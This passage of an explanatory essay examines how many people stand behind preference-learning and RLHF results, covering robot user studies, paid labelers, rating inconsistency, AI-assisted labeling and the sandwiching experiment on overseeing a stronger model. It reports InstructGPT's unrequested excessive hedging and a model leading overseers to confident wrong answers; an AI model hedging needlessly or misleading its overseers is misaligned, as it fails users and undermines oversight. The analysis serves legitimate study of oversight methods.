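Judging from the reported intervals, individual scores had a standard deviation of very roughly 3,200 points. A gap of 1.8 standard deviations is about 5,700 points, so men would have had to outscore women by about 65% for the study to detect the difference reliably. The measured gap was about one standard deviation. If the true gap were that size, a study with two groups of six would fail to detect it about two times in three.

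The gap by education was even wider. On the same task, agents taught by people with at least a bachelor's degree scored 77% higher than agents taught by people with a high school diploma. Only three of the sixteen participants were in the high school group, and this gap was also counted as no difference.

None of this is good evidence that men or graduates make better teachers. The intervals for men and women are consistent with anything from a slight female advantage to a male lead of more than 70%, and with several comparisons a fairly large gap could easily turn up by chance. The p-value of 0.085 may also make the gap look more convincing than it is. Two comparisons on the pendulum task have nearly identical averages and intervals but p-values of 0.258 and 0.742. These add up to exactly one, as they would if the researchers had run one-sided tests in opposite directions. If the test for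 men and women was also one-sided, the two-sided value would be about 0.17. It is still unknown whether the method works equally well for everyone.

### How a simulated teacher works

Suppose researchers want to use a simulated teacher to test an algorithm on a simulated two-legged robot that already has a reward function for walking.

1. The robot tries out movements, and the software selects two short clips.
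2. The simulated teacher adds up the true reward in each clip. One might total 31 points and the other 30.
3. It labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. It records a tie only if the totals are equal.
4. The reward model trains on these labels, and the robot trains on the reward model. Neither receives the true reward.
5. The researchers use the true reward to measure how well the trained robot walks.

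Kaufmann and colleagues think simulated labels belong in every evaluation, but they point out that the usual way of ranking algorithms, by how many labels each needs, can be unfair. One algorithm might need fewer labels because it asks harder questions, and so take up more of a person's time. Simulated labels don't show this extra time because a program answers hard and easy questions equally fast.

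Step 3 also differs from human judgment. The simulated teacher prefers a 31-point clip to a 30-point clip as firmly as it prefers it to a 2-point clip, while a person might see no difference between the first two.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated teachers with 2,033 people in 46 countries. The tasks were standing, walking and running, all with the same simulated two-legged robot. Feedback came in ten rounds. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, the majority answer became the label, and 100 of those labels went into training. Each training run used 1,000 labels in total, and the whole study collected about 280,000 individual answers. Muslimani and Taylor's list gives this study 50 participants, which is the number who judged each pair. Correcting the entry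 leaves the list's median at 19 but raises the top of its range from 143 to 2,033.

The table shows the robots' performance as a share of what a robot achieves when it trains directly on the true reward. The last round of feedback came at step 190,000.

| Task | Crowd, up to step 190,000 | Simulated, up to step 190,000 | Crowd, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
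| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The robots trained on the crowd's feedback kept pace until the last round, then fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to improve a robot's behavior further once it is nearly right. One robot that the crowd had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

After one round of feedback, robots trained by the crowd scored 0.87 at walking, compared with 0.69 for those trained by the simulated teacher, and also did better on the other two tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this early advantage to ties. When both clips showed aimless movement, the crowd often expressed no preference, but the simulated teacher never recorded a tie in that round.

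Agreement between labelers may not be a reliable sign of label quality. The crowd agreed only slightly more than chance in the first round and moderately in the last, but its labels seemed to help least in the last rounds. Training only on the first-round pairs with the most agreement didn't help much either, and gave 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.87 for pairs picked at random.

In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues write that the results "justify the use of synthetic labellers" for developing these methods. But in their conclusion they warn that results from simulated teachers may not generalize to people. This caution seems right, since users get the robot at the end of training, when the gap between simulated and human teachers was largest.

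A sample of 2,033 people also has its limits. Metcalf and colleagues trained ten robots per condition to allow for chance, but the ten crowd-taught robots for each task drew on the same pool of crowd answers, so there is no way to tell how much the result would change with a different crowd. Teaching by the majority vote of 50 strangers is also very different from one person showing a household robot what to do, because the vote cancels out individual mistakes and tastes.

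More importantly, the study used a single learning algorithm. Researchers mostly use simulated teachers to find out which of two algorithms is better, and an experiment with only one can't show whether the same algorithm would win with human teachers. Muslimani and Taylor's cart-pole study, which had twelve participants, is more informative. Their method beat PEBBLE with both human and simulated teachers. This is the right comparison, though it covers only one pair of algorithms on one easy task.

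### Two studies from 2026

Two recent user studies also compare algorithms using human teachers, and both make fairly broad claims from small samples. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 people aged 20 to 39 from a university campus. Their method uses hypothetical changes to the robot's surroundings to create questions that are meant to reveal more about a person's preferences. For example, a participant might choose between two routes for a delivery robot after a stretch of grass is changed to gravel. Each participant used this method and two rivals on two tasks, one with a delivery robot and one with a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and answered six questions per task.

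Tung and colleagues told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, rather than letting them choose their own goals. The researchers had turned these goals into a true reward function, so they could measure how closely each learned reward matched it. On the delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78 for CRED, against 0.57 and 0.38 for the two other methods. On the table task, it was 0.97, against 0.75 and 0.51. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer and less mentally demanding.

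According to its abstract, CRED "significantly outperforms" leading methods in accuracy. This is true of three of the four accuracy comparisons in the user study. The exception is 0.97 versus 0.75 on the table task, where a few participants had results far from the rest. A study in which 25 people each try every method has 80% power to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the sample was reasonable for finding large improvements. It provides weaker support for the claim that "real users" prefer CRED, because all the participants came from one campus and used it for a single session, too short for any novelty effect to fade.

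*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tests a way of learning from ratings of single clips. It only requires higher-rated clips to score above lower-rated ones, whereas an older method assigns each rating a fixed range of scores. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target and six rated clips of a hopping robot. Seven of the eight worked or studied in computing or AI.

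The researchers trained both methods on each person's ratings. The new method did significantly better on both tasks, with every p-value below 0.006 and differences of more than two standard deviations. Participants rated in very different ways, using anywhere from 4 to 12 levels, and the researchers conclude that their method is robust to the variability of human feedback. Eight people are enough to show that the method can handle some variety, but too few to represent the range of teachers it would have in practice, especially since nearly all eight know the field.

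The published statistics for the hopping robot fit one observation per person, but those for the robot arm fit only five observations, so two people's results may be missing from that test.

The claim about workload is weaker. Participants rated their workload at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers take this as a sign that rating clips is easy enough to be practical. But they introduced the survey after the first three people had finished, so the average reflects at most five people. Nobody did the same task by comparing pairs, so there is also no evidence that rating is easier than comparing.

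### Why eight people can sometimes be enough

These studies are useful despite their small size. Each participant taught with every method, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. The studies also measured outcomes by scores on a known reward, which is more reliable than asking participants how well they think the robot did.

If two methods were equally good, each person would have an even chance of getting the better robot from either one. The probability that all seven people get it from the same method would then be 1 in 64, so such a result is good evidence of a real difference. With five people the probability is 1 in 16, which misses the usual threshold for significance. Seven people with the same result can therefore settle which of two algorithms is better for people like them on that task, but not how much better it is or whether it is better for everyone.

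A robot's score is sometimes a poor measure of what it learned from people. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained agents from fixed recordings of earlier behavior and replaced the true reward with a constant, which contains no information about the task. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the agent scored 1,193 with the constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward, while an agent acting at random scored 18. Across the 17 sets of recordings they tried, the constant reward lowered performance by 20% or more, by their measure, on only five. On the others, a good score would be poor evidence that a method had learned anything from human preferences, because the recordings already contained enough good behavior to copy.

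Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn from when an episode ends. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, an agent that collects any positive reward at each moment will learn to stay upright without being told to. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for this reason. In the 2026 rating study, the hopping robot's episodes could still end early. This was true for both methods, so the comparison between them is still fair, but people's ratings may not fully explain how well the robots hopped.

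Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people taught an agent to circle a maze counterclockwise, a behavior that never appeared in full in the recordings. All six succeeded, which shows, as the 2017 backflip did not, that the method can work for people outside the research team. But with six participants, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

Researchers can know the true reward in a user study only if they tell participants what to want. The study then measures how well a method learns an assigned goal, whereas preference learning is usually meant for goals that people already have and can't easily write down. Tung and colleagues suggest that the unusual results on their table task may have come from participants who ignored the instructions. Some of them may have cared more about a short route than about the electronics, and a robot that learned this correctly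 would have received a low score.

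## The paid labelers behind language-model training

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic extended preference learning from simulated robots to language models. No formula can score a summary or a piece of advice, so they had no true reward to check their results against. Often, the labelers who supplied the training data also judged the finished model. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, had about 40 labelers.

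### Who the labelers were

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) bought the labels for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They report the number of labels rather than the number of labelers. For each label, a worker picked the best of four texts. The team used 5,000 labels to teach a model to write cheerfully, 5,000 to teach it to write descriptively, and up to 60,000 each for summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions to which several trusted workers had given the same answer, and dropped freelancers who did badly.

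Labelers in a 2019 study judged summaries differently from the researchers, so some of the same researchers kept much closer control the following year. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. During paid training, the researchers showed labelers which summaries they themselves preferred and why. They kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. The labelers made nearly 65,000 comparisons, and usually only one person judged each pair. Twenty-one labelers answered a demographic survey, so at least that many took part. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

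Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Applicants ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement on each task. They also graded how well applicants answered delicate prompts. The contractors they hired were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

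A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but they all come from one person reading one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed comparisons from different prompts and treated each as a separate training example, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fit its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Processing each prompt's comparisons as a group solved the problem. Treating related judgments as independent also makes confidence intervals unreliable.

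For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreeing with anyone about which answer was better. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did tell workers that lying isn't helpful.

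A headcount can overstate how many people a model learned from. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. It had 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data. The number of equal contributors who would give the same spread is

$$\text{equivalent number of people} = \frac{1}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is each person's share of the data. Even if the busiest five did equal amounts of work and so did the other 51, the answer is only about 18.

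### What an agreement rate of 73% means

Three of the OpenAI projects report almost the same rate of agreement between labelers.

| Project | Options | Labelers with each other | Labelers with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful writing | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 72% | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | 2 | 73% | 74% |
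| Ouyang and colleagues | 2 | 73% | About 75% sought in hiring |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. The figures for Ziegler and colleagues come from their appendix. Their main text gives 38% and 46% as the researchers' agreement with labelers, but the appendix gives those as the labelers' agreement with each other. The mix-up obscures how much researchers and labelers differed on summaries. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time.

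Stiennon and colleagues closed that gap. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The labelers therefore stood in for the researchers about as well as another researcher could have. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, so part of what looks like a difference in taste disappears with discussion.

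A rate of 72% can arise in very different ways. Perhaps each comparison has a better answer and each labeler independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 72% when $p$ is about 0.83. Or perhaps everyone agrees on 44% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Majority votes can help tell these apart. If labelers usually pick the better answer but sometimes slip, the majority choice of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If they are guessing on the hard cases, a majority vote won't help and the figure should stay at 72%. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rose to 77%, which suggests that most disagreements were not coin tosses.

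That still doesn't make the majority right. If 83% of people wanted short summaries and 17% wanted long ones, the numbers would be the same, and a reward model trained on them would learn to favor short summaries, even though about one person in six wanted long ones.

### When the same pool trains and tests the model

Ziegler and colleagues tested their summarizer on 1,024 Reddit posts, with three Scale AI labelers voting on each. The labelers preferred the model's summary to a human-written one 96% of the time. With that many posts, the margin of error from sampling is only about one percentage point. But the labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human summary 97% of the time. The model had learned to copy, and 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries came straight from the source text.

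Copying from the source text keeps a summary truthful. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had given no instruction against copying. They think this only partly explains why labelers favored copied text, and that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it let them work quickly.

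The evaluation is circular. Labelers share a habit, such as favoring copied sentences. The reward model learns the habit, and training against that model strengthens it in the language model's answers. People with the same habit then judge those answers excellent. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model has fitted its labelers' preferences. More posts or votes from the same workforce would have made the 96% figure more precise but no more meaningful.

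Choosing labelers who agree with the researchers solves one problem but also screens out people with different tastes. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants like short answers and 40 like long ones. The researchers like short answers, so applicants who share that taste agree with them on 80% of the test questions on average, and the others agree on 65%. A 75% cutoff would remove most of the people who like long answers. The remaining labelers would train the model to be brief and then vote overwhelmingly for its answers, and their high agreement would look like a sign of good data.

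Whether a small team of labelers is a problem depends on the claim. Stiennon and colleagues define their goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. For that purpose, a small team that reliably imitates the researchers is enough. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples did so 43% of the time. This is good evidence that feedback can teach a model one group's standard for summaries, but much weaker evidence of what Reddit's readers want.

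### Testing with new labelers

The labelers who trained InstructGPT preferred its largest version to GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. To check whether InstructGPT had only learned these labelers' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired more people from the same companies. The new labelers had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

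They also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups, and tested them on the remaining one. With about 40 labelers, each group would have had roughly eight people. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the remaining group. The drop is small but larger than the reported uncertainty, so the models had probably learned a few quirks of individual labelers. Since labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice did.

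These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT's advantage came from the peculiarities of 40 people, but they don't show what would happen with a different kind of judge. The new labelers came from the same companies and did the same kind of paid work. Like the training labelers, they hadn't written the customers' prompts and had to guess what each customer wanted. The unscreened labelers agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones, 77% against 73%, so screening may have done less to create agreement than the hypothetical example suggests. However, the two groups may have judged different answers.

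Ouyang and colleagues write that although the literature speaks of "human preferences", they had aligned a model to the preferences of paid labelers who were following instructions. They say they aimed to show that the technique can align a model to one specific group for one application, and they deny that their labelers, their customers or they themselves are the right people to ask. Forty labelers are enough to support the narrow claim about one group, but not the broader claim that people usually mean when they say a model was trained on human preferences.

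Researchers have since collected opinions from far more varied people. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Some of them rated the same answer more than once, so researchers can check how consistent each of those people is. The agreement rates from the OpenAI projects don't measure this, because they compare different people.

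### Are the labels preferences at all?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have spent years studying how to combine people's preferences without asking whether the answers they combine are preferences at all. They draw on a long line of survey research. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the person's values.

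| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task demands it | Ratings of the same trivial text vary wildly | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment the person puts together on the spot | The answer shifts with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
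| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a faulty task | The rating makes no sense for the text | Fix the task or screen labelers |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps still a weak one | The answer holds over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

To check whether a labeler's answers are consistent, researchers can repeat a question in a later session, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. These checks would not reveal that labelers interpret a word differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while answering different questions. Researchers need other methods to discover this, such as interviewing labelers about how they read the instructions.

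In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

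Of these 136 cases, 44 involved exactly the same text, and the researchers classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. This percentage doesn't estimate how many labels are meaningless, because the analysis included only cases where the ratings disagreed and left out everyone who gave the same answer twice. The researchers also classed every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, as a non-attitude. That result is close to true by definition, because they define non-attitudes partly by whether the content gives a person any basis for a preference. A person who has an opinion may also change their score, since people using PRISM see answers from several models, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to worse answers.

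Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. If four fifths of them differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average. Yet the 44 identical cases average 35. The 23.7 figure may come from a different set of cases.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. In it, 100 people rated pairs of requests with similar meanings. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and zero to a request for ways to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. The number of raters is respectable, but three pairs are a very small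 sample of wordings. Some people may also have failed to see that two technical requests meant the same thing, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than their values.

The most consequential result is that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. People with below-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. One possible explanation for the gap is that a person who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether removing highly inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. It therefore isn't clear which verdicts are right.

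Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which remain among people who passed attention checks. They also report that age, politics and other traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, which would make the problem difficult to solve at the hiring stage. Nor, they argue, could a more elaborate statistical model correct for the noise, because a model can weight an unstable preference but can't recover one that never existed. This argument is persuasive for greetings, but it matters less when two answers plainly differ in quality, where they accept that most people probably do have stable preferences. It is still unclear how much of a typical training set is made up of each kind of comparison.

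### How instructions and wording change the answers

If people form some preferences while answering, how they are asked should affect which preferences they form. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's excessive hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

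Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of influence experimentally in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Every algorithm that learns from preferences makes an assumption about how people form them. If people form their preferences differently, the algorithm will learn the wrong goal even from sincere answers.

In one task, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One three-move clip might show the vehicle driving away from the goal and collecting two coins, for a total of −1. Another might show it heading straight for the goal, for a total of −3. Most algorithms assume that people add up the points within each clip and so prefer the one with the coins. But a person might judge which clip shows better decisions. The detour leaves the vehicle six moves farther from the goal than the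 direct route does, so even with the two coins it will finish four points behind. Researchers call the points lost through such poor decisions regret. A third approach is to judge a clip by how much it improves the expected final score, which differs from regret only when luck affects what happens.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow one approach or another without changing what was worth points. Showing participants the relevant totals or training them to use the intended approach brought their choices close to it. Showing totals can't work in practice, because it requires knowing the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. Changing only the wording of the question also moved people's choices, but the effect was significant only for some approaches in some settings. The training stopped working when participants had to apply it to a new task, possibly because the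 process had tired them out.

The three approaches mostly coincide when people judge a single chatbot answer, so these results apply more directly to agents that take many steps, though the general point probably applies to chatbots too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed a system would learn from them. They see this flexibility as useful, since better questions could produce data that suits the algorithm. It also means two teams could hire the same people, show them the same clips and get different preferences.

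### Labels made with AI help

Human-feedback research assumes that paid labelers make their judgments themselves. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, checked this on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 submissions they had made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably over that period.

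The result is less precise than it looks because so many submissions came from only 408 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide as it would be if the submissions were independent. A sample of roughly 4,200 independent submissions would give the same precision. The width mostly comes from a few heavy users. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

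Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% reported ever using AI on a study. A method that lets people answer without revealing what they did gave 14%. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT every week, so if those weekly users behaved like the 408 workers, the true figure would be above 40%. Many people had probably forgotten or preferred not to say, which is a reason to distrust estimates based on self-reports.

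Other estimates of AI use are much higher. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) planned an experiment with 50 people per condition because earlier estimates ranged from 5% to 35%. If only 1% of people used AI, about 60% of groups of 50 would include no AI users. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written answers reported seeing AI-generated ones. This result is compatible with a low rate, because even if only 1% of answers came from AI, a batch of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

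The 1% figure may not apply to labelers. AI help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which describes much professional labeling. More than half the assisted submissions used AI to give a preference, evaluation or other subjective answer. Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, but three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

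The labeling workforce is also much larger than it was for InstructGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarize what the user wanted, and rate and criticize several possible answers. Cox later reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that some of the company's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three OpenAI contractors he interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it. The interviews and the internal documents he obtained show that some contractors use AI for this work, but not how often.

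Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the company considers unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but most of these signs appear only in written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks the one it picks leaves little for a reviewer to notice. Prolific's detector has the same limitation because it checks only free-text answers. About half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats.

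Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. If a tenth of labelers chose at random, a true 60–40 preference would appear as 59–41, and by Lee's formula the number of judgments needed to detect it would rise from 263 to about 325. If that tenth always chose the opposite of what they believed, the preference would appear as 58–42 and take about 411 judgments to detect. A large project could collect the extra judgments in either case. Labelers' use of AI is harder to correct for, because those who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, and hiring more of them won't cancel those mistakes out.

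## Ten people supervising a stronger model, and the larger tests that followed

InstructGPT's labelers could usually tell which of two answers was better by reading them. This gets harder when the model has more knowledge than the person judging its answers. The best-known early experiment on supervising such a model had ten participants, and the published results include data from eight of them. Two later studies, with 192 and 106 participants, tested similar questions with less encouraging results.

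### How sandwiching works

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed practicing alignment on models that already know more than some people about some subject. In Cotra's example, GPT-3 had probably learned enough from medical text to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. The challenge was to get the good advice out of it without asking a doctor.

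In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model with the oversight method the researchers are testing. When they think they have succeeded, the experts check the results. The researchers then improve the method and start again. Cotra agreed with a reader who wrote that the experts, and any data from them, must be completely absent until the check, since the aim is to practice for a time when no expert can help.

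The same reader compared the problem to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but knows less law than the lawyer. An owner who was also a legal expert would usually end up with a better contract, and the reader thought people had tried for centuries without finding a good way to close that gap.

### Ten participants, two of them removed

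At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment based on this proposal, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the proposal by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful.

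One group answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, which ranges from high-school subjects to professional law. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. The time limit let capable readers stand in for non-experts, an idea from a comment on Cotra's post.

The labeling company Surge AI supplied five people for each task. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. On each task, one person did so well alone that Bowman and colleagues left them out of the results.

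| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Four people alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Four people with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| The removed person, alone | 84% | 89% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a reward model scored highest. The group vote gave more weight to people who were more confident.

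Bowman and colleagues had a good reason to remove the two high scorers, because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model and these two knew more. But the researchers made that decision after seeing the scores, and it lowered the baseline. With everyone included, the unaided averages would be 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. The paper does not report the removed pair's aided scores. If the model did not change their scores, the average gain would be about 15 points instead of 18 on MMLU and 23 instead of 28 on QuALITY.

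The gain is therefore still large, but it applies only to people who needed help. Each removed participant scored higher alone than the other four did when they voted as a group with the model's help, though on different questions. A short screening test before the experiment would have avoided the problem.

All participants worked with the model first and alone second. Bowman and colleagues point out that practice would raise the unaided scores and so make the model look less useful. Tiredness or boredom would have the opposite effect, and the design can't separate these effects from practice. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, but they seem to have learned little from it, since their aided scores improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

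### How precise is 75.4%?

The MMLU result averages about 400 answers from four people, who each answered the same 100 questions. Its margin of error depends on what counts as an independent observation.

| Independent unit | Number | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 400 | ±4 points |
| Each question | 100 | ±8 points |
| Each person, assuming their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points | 4 | ±8 points |

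Counting answers would be right if each person's success on a question were independent of everyone else's, and counting questions would be right if all four people always succeeded or failed together. The last row needs an assumption about the standard deviation because Bowman and colleagues report only that everyone scored above 71% with help. The standard deviation could be anything up to about 9 points, and that upper limit would give a margin of ±14 points.

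The group vote helps to choose between the first two rows. If four people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their vote should be right at least 85% of the time. On MMLU it was right 78% of the time, so the four must have tended to get the same questions wrong, perhaps because they were all consulting the same model. The margin on MMLU is therefore probably closer to 8 points than to 4. On QuALITY the vote was right 86% of the time, roughly the minimum expected for unrelated mistakes, so 4 points is a better guess there.

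Even on the pessimistic assumption, the benefit of the model's help is clear. The aided and unaided MMLU scores come from separate sets of 100 questions, so the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points, and the true gain could be anywhere from 5 to 31 points around the measured 18. The lead over the model's best setting is less certain. It was about 10 points, barely more than its 8-point margin of error, which doesn't include variation between people.

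Bowman and colleagues wrote that their results did not justify relying on this method to oversee more capable systems, and gave six reasons. The experiment used unambiguous multiple-choice questions and no retraining. Participants learned the right answers as they went, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. Asking the model directly may not bring out all of its knowledge. Removing the two high scorers made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants were sometimes confident and wrong. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task.

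The fifth reason, perhaps the most worrying for safety, is overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. In one example, a participant had to work out which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant reset the conversation between questions to test whether the model would contradict itself. The model consistently favored democratic leadership and the participant agreed, but the correct answer was authoritarian leadership.

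The experiment was mainly meant to show that sandwiching was possible, which required tasks that people do badly alone and better with an unreliable model. Eight people were enough for that, but too few to show how much a typical non-expert would benefit.

### Knowing the answer or catching the mistake

The participants thought they had done well by questioning the model skillfully. They asked for facts before an answer, tested each option as a separate true-or-false question, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts and, in *Confirmation bias*, suggested a simpler explanation for the MMLU results, that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

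In the transcripts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If skillful questioning had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. A careful overseer would also ask more questions when something seemed wrong. The statistical tests treat about 400 answers as independent, although they come from a handful of people. One person who was talkative and often wrong could produce part of the pattern.

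A rough calculation gives the idea more support. Suppose people know the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \qquad k \approx 0.43$$

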